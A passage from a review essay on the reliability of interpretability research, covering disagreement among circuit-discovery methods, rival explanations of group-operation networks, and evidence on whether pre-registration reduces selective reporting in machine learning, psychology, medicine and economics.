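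One registered prediction failed. Mahale had expected discovered circuits and random circuits of the same sizes to have indistinguishable flip rates. Over the whole grid, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than the random ones (73.2% against 67.7%). This was another effect of size, because very large random circuits touch every component and always lead to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. So circuit discovery does find something real about the model, but not reliably enough for two analysts to give the same account.

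The disagreement would be less serious if circuits with different edges still carried out the same computation, so Mahale checked whether they gave correct answers on the same sentences. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of sentences, which is close to chance. For instance, two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015, so the circuits were clearly not interchangeable.

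However, accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and a third of the circuits had only ten edges. Many of those probably couldn't do the task at all. A researcher who got such a circuit would probably try other settings before publishing, so the grid includes many results that nobody would defend, even though each choice behind them is reasonable. But trying other settings after a poor result is the kind of unreported search that registration is meant to reveal.

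The study is a preprint by one author about one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, a model from another family, but had not run it when the August 2026 version appeared. Larger models have more components, so there is more room for disagreement, but it isn't obvious whether the flip rate would go up or down. The library also lacks some defensible kinds of ablation, so the grid doesn't cover everything a competent analyst might do.

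### One circuit with many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) introduced the library in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They studied a narrower question, how a given circuit's score depends on the scoring method. They compared the ablation methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same.

Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. The original test ablated whole heads outside the circuit, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual edges, which is arguably a better test because the circuit specifies which heads pass information to which. The median score was then well over 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the right name was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Scores fell when they replaced activity with activity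 from another sentence instead of an average, and fell again when they ablated at every word position.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score, and few readers would notice which order a paper had used. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then took the percentage, which here gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) ≈ 89%. Taking the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 ≈ 138%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real sentences.

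Some of this variation arises because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny model compiled from a written program, so they knew how it worked. The model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x, and one of its edges carries only each character's position. If a researcher sets that edge to zero, the position is lost and the model fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. If she replaces the edge's activity with activity from another input, the position stays the same and the output doesn't change, so the edge doesn't belong. Both results are correct. Similarly, zero ablation of GPT-2 can reveal the parts that make it produce a name at all, while researchers using average ablation take that behavior as given and find the parts that determine which of the names it produces.

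Two circuits that differ for this reason don't contradict each other. Some of the disagreement in the larger grid must be of this kind, but probably not most of it, since using the same kind of ablation reduced the flip rate only from 73.2% to 70.1%. Still, a researcher who can say which question she is asking has a reason for her choice of ablation, and a plan that gives that reason is better than one that only names the method.

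### Circuits from resampled data

Circuit discovery can produce different circuits even if the researcher keeps every setting the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like an average from a survey. They created 100 new datasets by picking prompts at random from an existing one, with repeats allowed, and ran circuit discovery on each. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three models and three tasks. The overlap was 79% when the datasets contained newly generated prompts, so it depends partly on how one resamples.

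They traced the instability to the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied from one prompt to the next by about half its average size. Exact effects take a long time to compute, so most software approximates them, and the approximations often varied by more than their average size. An edge is kept only if its score passes a cut-off, so a small change in score can add or remove it.

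Méloux and colleagues also changed the settings while keeping the data fixed. Their lowest overlap, 7%, came from indirect object identification in a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. But those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the 7% mainly reflects two bad circuits sharing a single edge. Their results for Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, are more informative. Six of seven configurations gave circuits that disagreed with the model on only 19% or 20% of prompts. One of these six circuits was the most typical, and the other five overlapped with it by 9% to 57%. Judging by performance alone, a researcher would have had no reason to prefer any one of the six.

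This might be non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well, or noise that more data would remove. Méloux and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish between the two. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 80%.

The choice of unit can even reverse a conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether a circuit stays the same across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from large components (attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them) and then from single neurons.

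With large components and the main scoring method, the components that appeared in at least half of the examples made up 89% of a typical example's circuit. Ablating one task's circuit damaged the other tasks about as much as its own, with a difference in accuracy of only 0.7 percentage points. With single neurons, the recurring part fell to 4% of the circuit and the difference in accuracy rose to 29 points. So a researcher studying large components could report that models use stable, general-purpose machinery, while one studying neurons could report specialised machinery that changes from example to example.

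This pattern held under both scoring methods that Li and Subramani tried, and when they replaced zero ablation with average ablation. The circuits themselves were much less robust. The circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A reader would therefore learn more about which components are in a circuit from the method than from the task. Broad comparisons of this kind seem to hold up better than lists of components when the method changes, so researchers who publish a list probably have more reason to register how they obtained it.

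### Two explanations of one network

Researchers can also disagree when they use the same model and the same task. The best-known case concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations. Five items can be reordered in 120 ways, called permutations, and applying one permutation after another always gives a permutation in the same set. The network receives two permutations and has to output the result of combining them. With this operation, the 120 permutations form what mathematicians call a group.

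Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each permutation *a* as a matrix ρ(a), such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer *c* by

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

the sum of the diagonal entries of the product, which is largest when *c* is the right answer. This is evidently the algorithm that Nanda had worked out before his team had its key evidence.

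Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup but reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all the permutations that put item 1 in fifth place. A typical neuron is active only when the combined permutation is not in a particular coset, and the network finds the answer by ruling out enough cosets.

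They checked each piece of evidence for the matrix account. The network's outputs correlated with the scores it predicts, and ablating the relevant weights hurt performance, but the coset account predicts both results too. They found no sign that the network stores or multiplies the matrices, except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number. They also replaced the function that sets a neuron's negative inputs to zero with one that makes them positive. This lowered the network's error, which fits the coset account, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

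Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons, but that neither had worked out how the neurons combine. They proposed an account that includes both properties. To test it, they turned each explanation into a program that has to prove a minimum accuracy from the network's weights, in less time than trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations would take. The program based on the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. The one based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time. It could guarantee nothing for about half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the rest.

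A failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the team also had to choose how to turn the explanation into a program. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. So the interventions were not a severe test of the coset account, although failing them would have counted against it.

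Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for auditing standards, and say that inconsistent methods made the two accounts impossible to compare. That doesn't seem quite right, since the teams used the same architecture and task. They differed in which pattern they noticed first and took to be basic. Registering the settings would not have prevented the disagreement. Registering a result that one account predicts and the other rules out might have helped, but someone would have needed to know both accounts to do that. The dispute may also be ongoing, since *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still builds on the matrix algorithm.

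### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), 70 teams independently analysed the same brain scans of people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about which brain regions respond to possible gains and losses, and no two teams analysed the scans in the same way. The share of teams reporting a significant effect was 84% for one hypothesis, about 6% for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five.

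If a share *p* of the teams say yes, the flip rate, or the probability that two randomly chosen teams disagree, is about 2p(1 − p). For the five contested hypotheses, this is between a third and just under a half. Mahale found that 39.5% of pairs disagreed about the broadest statement in the circuit study, which also had only two possible values. The two fields look about equally unstable on this comparison.

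But the two studies measure different kinds of variation. Each neuroscience team ran the analysis it thought best, so the results show how much competent analysts differ in practice. The grid of circuits gave every combination of settings equal weight, including some that hardly anyone would choose, so it shows how much analysts could differ. An interpretability version of the neuroscience experiment would give dozens of teams the same model and behaviour and ask each for a circuit. With small open models, this would be much cheaper than scanning brains.

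The neuroscience study also found that teams with different final answers often had very similar maps of brain activity at an intermediate stage, and diverged when they turned a map into a yes or a no. In circuit discovery, the cut-off similarly turns each edge's score into a decision to include or exclude it. Reporting the scores of all the edges, not just those above the cut-off, might remove some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the scores themselves depend heavily on the method. In Li and Subramani's experiments, two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

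### Room for selective reporting

It would clearly be easy to report circuits selectively. Of the specifications that yielded a claim, 47.9% pointed to the early layers and 43.6% to the late layers. If a researcher wanted to find the behaviour in the late layers and tried three of these specifications at random, her chance of getting at least one such result would be

1 − (1 − 0.436)³ ≈ 82%.

The figure for the early layers would be 86%. She could support either conclusion after an afternoon's work, and every setting in her paper would have a published precedent.

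This doesn't show that anyone has done so, because none of these studies looked at what researchers tried and left out. Researchers don't pick settings at random, and most probably don't mind which layers a behaviour turns out to be in. They are more likely to want a small circuit with a high score. Wang and colleagues could have raised their 87% by changing the order in which they averaged, so there is little sign that their choice was self-serving. But theirs is the only case where the alternatives are known in detail, and it can't settle the matter for the whole field. To find out how common selection is, someone would have to compare many published results with the full range of results that the same data allow, or with plans written beforehand.

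Registration would prevent this kind of selection, but it would not make the specifications agree. If two researchers each picked one of the 7,561 specifications at random, registered it, and reported what they found, they would still disagree 73.2% of the time. Readers would know that neither had searched for a convenient answer, but they would have no way to choose between the two reports. A registered specification is still arbitrary unless the researcher can give a reason for it, such as the question that a particular ablation answers.

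She can avoid relying on one arbitrary specification by registering the whole multiverse, as Mahale did, but she must still choose how to summarise it. Under the plan, the headline result was a flip rate of 73.2%, and Mahale noticed only afterwards how much of it came from circuit size. Circuit size also mattered for another registered prediction, that the filed statements would differ more often than the circuits' answers did. The gap was 33 percentage points over the whole grid, above the required 10, but it fell short of 10 at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reported the planned figures and the later breakdowns side by side. The 73.2% figure is relevant to a regulator who wants to know whether two filings would match, while 27.1% is the better guide for a researcher who wants to know whether the analyses agree on where GPT-2 does the task.

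## What pre-registration has done in machine learning and other sciences

Registration stops a researcher from reporting only the most convenient of several analyses if she follows her plan and publishes the result. In machine learning, three workshops have accepted papers before the experiments were run, which shows that the format can work in a fast-moving field. But most of the evidence on whether registration changes what people report comes from psychology and medicine. Psychology papers that a journal accepted before the results were known contain far fewer positive results than ordinary ones. The effect of merely posting a plan is less clear, and probably depends on how detailed the plan is and whether anyone enforces it.

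### Three workshops in machine learning

The first trial was a small one, run through a workshop at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision. Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) invited papers for it in *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*. They thought reviewers cared too much about small gains on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods, and that good ideas that failed went unpublished, so other groups wasted time trying them again. Authors had until 15 July to submit a paper without experiments. Reviewers judged whether the planned experiments could settle the hypothesis, and the experiments then ran from 6 August to 26 October, a little under 12 weeks.

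CVF's proceedings page, *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019), lists five papers from the workshop, while VisionBib's index, *Journals starting with prer*, lists seven. Neither includes rejected proposals, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

The next trial was at NeurIPS in December 2020. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) described it as a full pilot study in *The pre-registration experiment*. Reviewers again saw only a protocol and the arguments for it, and the final papers combined the proposal with the results. The published volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 papers and a preface. One of the workshop's eight contributed talks, about hostile agents in a type of game, has no matching paper in the volume, so at least one team that presented a plan did not publish its results there.

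Readers can check the order of events themselves for some of these papers. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) posted a first version of *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* on a public preprint server four weeks before the workshop, and a second, much longer version in June 2021. The server dated both versions, and the first is presumably the proposal.

Judging by their titles, none of the 23 papers is about how a trained network produces a particular behaviour. *On the Low-density Latent Regions of VAE-based Language Models* is probably the closest. In it, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) studied a kind of language model that compresses each text into a point in an internal space. They examined where the "holes" in that space are and how they affect the model's parts. This is research on a network's internals, though it is quite different from finding a circuit.

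The organisers repeated the workshop in 2021, and in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* they called the previous year's pilot successful and said that people had asked for another. According to their website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September, reviewers had about a week to read them, and decisions followed on 22 October. Authors then had until early May 2022 to submit their results, and a second review checked that they had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments. The first review took less than five weeks, which is quick for a journal but still a long wait for a researcher whose experiment takes an afternoon to run.

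The organisers accepted ten proposals, with submission numbers as high as 29. They may therefore have accepted about a third, although some numbers could belong to submissions that authors started and abandoned. According to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*, the final volume contains only three papers besides the preface, all of which match accepted proposals. None of the three is the accepted proposal on feature-importance methods, which estimate how much each part of an input matters to a network's decision.

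The seven missing papers matter because a promise of publication removes the bias towards positive results only if authors finish their studies. Perhaps these authors ran out of time or published elsewhere. But if people were more likely to finish when early results looked good, the three completed papers would make the proposed ideas look more successful than they were. The organisers published the list of proposals, so readers can at least see that seven papers are missing, whereas nobody outside the team would know if an ordinary paper went unfinished.

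The share of negative results would be the most useful number from these trials. The organisers covered it in a talk, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), whose abstract mentions a summary of positive and negative results but gives no figures. Counting negative results would first require a definition. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results in machine learning, calls a result negative when researchers can't reject the usual null hypothesis. It separates new methods that fail to beat the best existing ones from negative results about methods already in use. Even an agreed count would need a comparison with ordinary papers on similar ideas, and the workshops didn't include one.

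The workshop series seems to have ended after 2021 without making pre-registration a habit in machine learning. dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists proceedings for 2020 and 2021 and none since. The idea came back in 2026, when the organisers of the Empirical Theory workshop at the European Conference on Computer Vision planned to review short proposals and score them regardless of the experiments' results. They named recent workshops on mechanistic interpretability as examples of the understanding-based research they wanted to encourage in their own field.

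### Six students try a template

While the workshops tested a way of publishing, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, by Jake Hofman and colleagues, examined what individual researchers do when they have to write a plan. In predictive modelling, researchers train a model to forecast an outcome and care more about accuracy than about causes.

Hofman and his colleagues begin with an example of how much the framing of a problem can matter. Suppose researchers want to predict how widely people will share a social media post, based on who wrote it. If they predict whether it will be shared at least ten times, their accuracy is close to 100%. If they predict how many times it will be shared, the same kind of model explains only about 35% of the variation. The accuracy in the first case is high because very few posts are shared ten times. If only one in a hundred were, a model that always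 predicted "no" would be right 99% of the time. A researcher who tried both framings could publish the first result as a success and leave out the second.

Their template has two parts. Researchers fill in the first before training any model. They state the question, the outcome and how they will measure it, the input variables, how they will build the training and test data, any changes to the data, the measure of success, and the methods they will compare against. They can look at individual variables beforehand, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. Then they train and adjust models freely. Before opening the test data, they fill in the second part, which records the final model and its settings, whether they have already seen the test data, any further analyses they plan, and any changes from the first part.

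This arrangement addresses some of the concerns about planning too early, because the researcher can explore between the two parts. A circuit study could work similarly. The researcher would state the behaviour and the measure, search for a circuit on one set of prompts, and register the circuit before testing it on held-out prompts.

The team tried the template with six PhD students who worked on machine learning, in separate 90-minute video sessions. The students had to predict depression among American teenagers from survey data. The survey had 12 questions that could serve as the outcome and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, the students received a copy of the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could get to know the variables without learning which ones were related.

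Two of the students used a question about general happiness as the outcome, and four picked other questions. Five predicted categories and one predicted a number. Several left parts of their plans open until the team reminded them to commit. One had planned to fill gaps in the data with the average answer and later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. The plan did constrain this student, though it may have made the analysis slightly worse. The template would have allowed the change if the student had reported it.

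At the end, the team asked the six participants what they would do if the model did worse on the test data than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described changing the model and then going back to the test data, which would bias the result unless they reported it. Two of those three thought they should be able to keep revising their registration as they went, which would defeat its purpose. The team had explained that purpose to them earlier in the session.

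All but one of the students saw value in the template, and four mentioned that it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing results. The team believes several students might have reported biased estimates without it. That is plausible, but the study had no control group, and the students were describing what they would do in a hypothetical situation. The study is better evidence that people misunderstand registration than that registration improves their results.

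In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Hullman is cautious about the study she helped to run. The students' interpretations of registration varied almost as much as their approaches to the problem, and she thinks it would be dangerous to treat registration alone as a mark of good science. One student worried that people could lie about what they had already tried, and Hullman agrees that registration remains an honour system. Another realised that his earlier work on identifying behaviours in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, would have been hard to register because it was exploratory.

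### How many results come out positive

Psychology has comparative data that the machine-learning workshops lack. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports, all they could find in psychology up to November 2018, with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. They counted a paper as positive if its results fully or partly supported its first hypothesis. By this measure, 96% of the ordinary papers were positive, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

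Self-selection could explain part of the difference. Researchers may choose the registered format when they doubt a hypothesis, since they will get a publication either way. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, and people often replicate a finding because they doubt it. But the 30 registered reports on new questions supported their hypothesis 50% of the time, so replications explain little of the gap.

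A simple calculation shows that self-selection cannot explain all of it. Suppose a share π of the hypotheses is true, and that each paper runs one test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The share of positive results should then be

0.80π + 0.05(1 − π).

If about half of the hypotheses are true (π = 0.52), this gives 44%, the rate in the registered reports. Even if every hypothesis is true, it gives only 80%. To reach 96% without any selective reporting, psychologists would need to test only true hypotheses and detect the effect almost every time. Counting partial support as a positive result can raise the rate above 80%, but it is still hard to believe that the ordinary papers reached 96% without dropping some negative results or turning them into positive ones. The gap between 80% and 44% could come mostly from which hypotheses people chose to test.

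Registered reports also combine a detailed plan with outside review and a promise to publish, so they can't show what a plan does on its own. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024) looked at studies registered without that promise. They compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or a badge for registration with 193 related studies that were not registered. They expected the registered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The registered studies did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

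The larger samples make the result harder to interpret because they increase the chance of detecting a real effect, so registered studies should have had more positive results if nothing else had changed. A drop in selective reporting could have offset this. But the simplest explanation is that people can still leave a disappointing study unpublished after registering a plan. Acceptance in advance largely prevents this, so if that explanation is right, much of the effect of registered reports comes from the promise to publish.

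Medicine provides the main evidence on the other side. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that a US government institute had funded to test drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. In 2000, the United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers declare a trial's main outcome beforehand. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

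Self-selection is a less likely explanation here, because all the later trials were registered, not just those by the most careful researchers. The institute presumably reviewed the plans before funding the trials in both periods, so outside review probably didn't change much either. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Before 2000, researchers could more easily have made such an outcome the main result.

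But registration wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations for the drop from 57% to 8%: the share of trials that used a placebo and industry funding. The drop is large enough that registration probably contributed, but nobody knows how much.

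What the plans specify may help explain why the psychology and medicine results differ. A large heart trial is expensive and well known, so its results are likely to be published whatever they are, and the researchers' main freedom is in choosing which outcome to emphasise. Requiring them to name one outcome in advance removes much of that freedom. Many psychology plans leave more choices open, and a small study can go unpublished without anyone noticing.

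Research in economics supports this reading. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. When researchers or journals select for significance, too many results fall just past the significance threshold. The team found no evidence that registration by itself reduced this pattern, but found signs of less selection when researchers had also written a full analysis plan. Economists who write full plans may also be more careful in other ways, and none of these studies assigned researchers to register at random, so they can't fully separate the effect of the plan from such differences.

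### How closely papers follow their plans

Pre-registration can't do much if researchers depart from their plan without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies published in *Psychological Science* with a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. One of the others disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample size, data exclusion rules and statistical analysis, which pre-registration is supposed to settle in advance.

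*Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, compared the hypotheses in 459 registrations with those in the resulting articles. Researchers left out at least one registered hypothesis in more than half of the studies, added one in more than half, and changed the direction of a prediction in about a fifth. These changes resemble HARKing, but the team did not find enough evidence that added or changed hypotheses were more likely to have significant results than the rest. Some researchers may have written careless plans, or dropped a hypothesis because a reviewer asked for a shorter paper.

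Medical researchers also report outcomes that differ from the ones they planned, even in journals that endorse strict reporting rules. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

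These figures show that posting a plan does not make researchers follow it, and that reviewers often fail to compare the plan with the paper. Registration may still be useful, because without the plans nobody could have counted the deviations, and the same researchers might have changed even more. The studies also treat all deviations alike, although some are improvements, such as the better way of filling gaps that the student in Hofman's study gave up.

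This suggests that pre-registration in interpretability needs reviewers to compare the plan with the paper and ask about any differences. The comparison would be easier than in medicine if the plan included the analysis code, because a program could then list every changed line.

### A retraction over what was planned

In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, which seemed to offer direct evidence for registration. Four laboratories each discovered four new effects, and all four laboratories then tried to replicate all 16. They used large samples, registered their studies and shared their methods. The replications gave a significant result in the expected direction 86% of the time, compared with about 50% in earlier projects that had replicated published findings. The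 co-authors included Leif Nelson, who had co-written *False-Positive Psychology*, and Brian Nosek, a founder of the organisation that runs the Open Science Framework.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with the project's records and found that the laboratories had registered the individual experiments but not the analysis of how often they replicated. The paper's title was based on that analysis, and the paper stated that it had been registered. The project had originally aimed to study whether effects shrink as people repeat an experiment.

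The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors' reasons included the false statement about registration, a misleading account of the hypotheses the project was designed to test, and measures and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the statement about registration but disputed the other concerns.

The replications themselves may still be sound, but the 86% figure was never good evidence that registration in particular makes findings more reliable. The laboratories also used large samples and shared their methods, and no comparison group worked without these practices. Many effects discovered with large samples should replicate even without registration.

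The case also shows that a registration can mislead even expert readers, who could easily have assumed that the main claim had a dated plan because every experiment had one. An interpretability paper could have the same problem if the researchers registered 16 ablations and then, after seeing the results, chose the measure for a general claim about all of them. Readers would need to check that the plan covers the claim in the title as well as the experiments behind it. Bak-Coleman and Devezer could check this because the laboratories had left a public record.

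## Interpretability studies that registered their predictions

A few interpretability researchers have written down predictions before looking at their results, and readers can check these records much as Bak-Coleman and Devezer checked the retracted psychology paper. One team recorded its predictions informally in 2023. Three preprints from 2026 are more formal, with numerical thresholds and lists of failures. The records show that the researchers acknowledged some failed predictions, but they are weak evidence of when the researchers made those predictions.

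### Guessing how a maze-solver works

In 2023, Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer studied a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead. The team wanted to know what inside the network determines which one the mouse goes to.

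Team members recorded their own predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. After the first phase of experiments, but before publishing any results, they posted a list of questions and asked readers to answer with probabilities. They promised to publish the results whether or not these were impressive. The questions come first in the series of posts that TurnTrout (2023), in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, put together (the name is Turner's username). They included:

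- Can a linear probe about halfway through the network recover the position of the cheese with more than 70% accuracy?
- Will the team conclude that the network has a single goal, several goals that different situations activate, or something stranger?
- In at least 75% of random mazes, can the team easily send the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations?
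- Can the team change where the mouse is trying to go without affecting its general ability to solve mazes?

On the last question, one reader put the probability at 80%, another at 30%, and a third at about 12%. The third estimate excluded the simple trick of changing the network's internal representation of the cheese's location.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. They also identified eleven channels, or grids of activations, that track where the cheese is.

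The question about sending the mouse elsewhere is harder to score because the team had not defined "easily" or "a range of places". *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the first results post, describes setting a single activation to +5.5, after which the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. Some places were harder to reach than others. In *Paper* (2023), a post announcing the finished article, Turner, Mini and colleagues reported that changing all the cheese channels worked better than changing only one. They also found that the mouse was harder to steer the further the target lay from its usual path to the corner. The editing partly worked, so two readers could reasonably score the prediction differently.

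A longer questionnaire had eleven statements about which distances would predict whether the mouse takes the cheese. The team later tested such distances with regressions. The coefficient for the distance between the cheese and the square where the mouse must choose a path kept the same sign in every regression, while the coefficients for most other distances often changed sign. On a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line version of that distance stopped being predictive in some regressions.

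This is a record of forecasts, with no analysis plan. Outsiders can't date the team's private predictions, but the readers' answers are publicly dated and show how surprising the results were to people who had not seen them. However, the questions gave some of the answers away. One asked whether the network stores its influences in an obviously interpretable way, such as a positive activation for the place the mouse is trying to reach, which is close to what the team later reported. One reader gave that a 90% chance. Another warned that talking to the team about the results might have influenced his or her answers.

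### A grammar rule that a model learns and loses

Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar kept a much more detailed record for *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained language models with 11.5 million parameters and tested them on openings such as "Sue cried because", where the next pronoun should be "she". One model trained on web text got 94% of these right early in training and almost none by the end, although examples of the rule continued to appear in the text. Models trained on simple stories, where the rule has much more support, continued to follow it.

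Li and Sreedhar think that the rule competes with the general tendency to write "he", and that the winner depends on how often the training text supports the rule. They tracked the competition with the margin

log p(she) − log p(he),

averaged over prompts with a girl's name. In two of the three main web runs, the margin fell below zero within 100 training steps of the point where the behaviour collapsed. The third run failed a check that they had set for the measure in advance, so they did not score it.

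The researchers kept their predictions, metrics and thresholds in a version-control repository, tagged the document, and added later changes as dated amendments. They committed the scoring code before reading the results. For the main interventions, they also wrote a second scoring program from the registered text alone, and the two programs had to agree on made-up data before anyone opened the real results. This left them little freedom to reinterpret a prediction when scoring it.

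Of 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or an intervention had failed its checks. For each of seven groups of predictions, Li and Sreedhar had also named a result that would count as a serious failure of the whole group. Two of the seven occurred.

Two of the failed predictions came from a theory about which rules survive. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that rules with more support relative to the competing pattern would do better, and that two gender rules would have the least relative support. The rank correlation between relative support and success was +0.8 in one set of web runs but −0.5 in the other two, with only three or four rules in each set. Two other rules had less relative support than the gender rules. Li and Sreedhar then found that their counting program had missed every girl's name in the web text, because it could only match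 names that were a single token. A simpler count put the gender rules last, but they made it after seeing the outcomes, so they left it as a prediction for later runs.

Li and Sreedhar could destroy the rule in the story-trained models by changing "she" to "he" after girls' names. They predicted that adding supporting sentences to the web text would restore it in the models trained on that text, but it did not recover properly in any run, even when the supporting sentences were three times as dense as in the stories. About a third of the added sentences had come after the rule collapsed, so Li and Sreedhar registered an amendment and moved all of the sentences to before the collapse. This also failed. In one run, the model followed the rule perfectly while the added sentences lasted, then lost it again.

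This failure became half of the paper's main finding, that such rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore. Li and Sreedhar write that this one-way control was "registered in advance". They did register the test, but they predicted the opposite result. The finding is still better supported than an ordinary failed experiment, because they had defined beforehand what would count as a recovery. The evidence comes from one rule in one very small model, with three runs per condition.

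Only part of this work is interpretability, since most of the predictions are about behaviour and the margin comes from the model's output. The part closest to a circuit study traced the margin to individual attention heads. In the models that kept the rule, one head in the last layer accounted for 75–90% of the effect. Li and Sreedhar wrote the plan for this analysis after they knew the registered results, and label it descriptive.

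### Interference in merged models

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied what happens inside merged models. A developer can merge two skills by taking the weight changes that a model underwent when trained on each task and adding both to the original model. When the merged model works badly, researchers often blame interference between the two changes. Zhu measured this at each layer as the cross-term

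I = h(both) − h(A only) − h(B only) + h(neither),

where h is the layer's activity with the changes in brackets. Suppose a unit's activity is 1 in the original model, 3 with change A and 4 with change B. If the changes simply added up, the merged model would give 6. If it gives 7, the cross-term is 1.

Zhu then subtracted the cross-term while the model was running. In a model merged from coding and safety training, this removed about 19% of the interference visible in the output. Equally large changes in other directions did not help or made things worse. But in merged models whose scores had collapsed, removing the cross-term repaired none of the damage. Zhu concluded that the cross-term accompanies the collapse but does not cause it.

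The plan's first version is dated 2 August 2026, and Zhu kept the full text of all seven versions. Most predictions had a stated confidence, such as 70%. Of the 14 predictions in the original study, 7 held, 4 failed and 3 held only in part.

Readers can check Zhu's stated confidences against the results. Ten predictions had numerical confidences, which add up to 600%, so about six should have held if Zhu was well calibrated. Five held and one split, which is close, though ten forecasts are too few to prove much. Zhu gave the other four predictions only a "high" confidence, and two of those held and two split.

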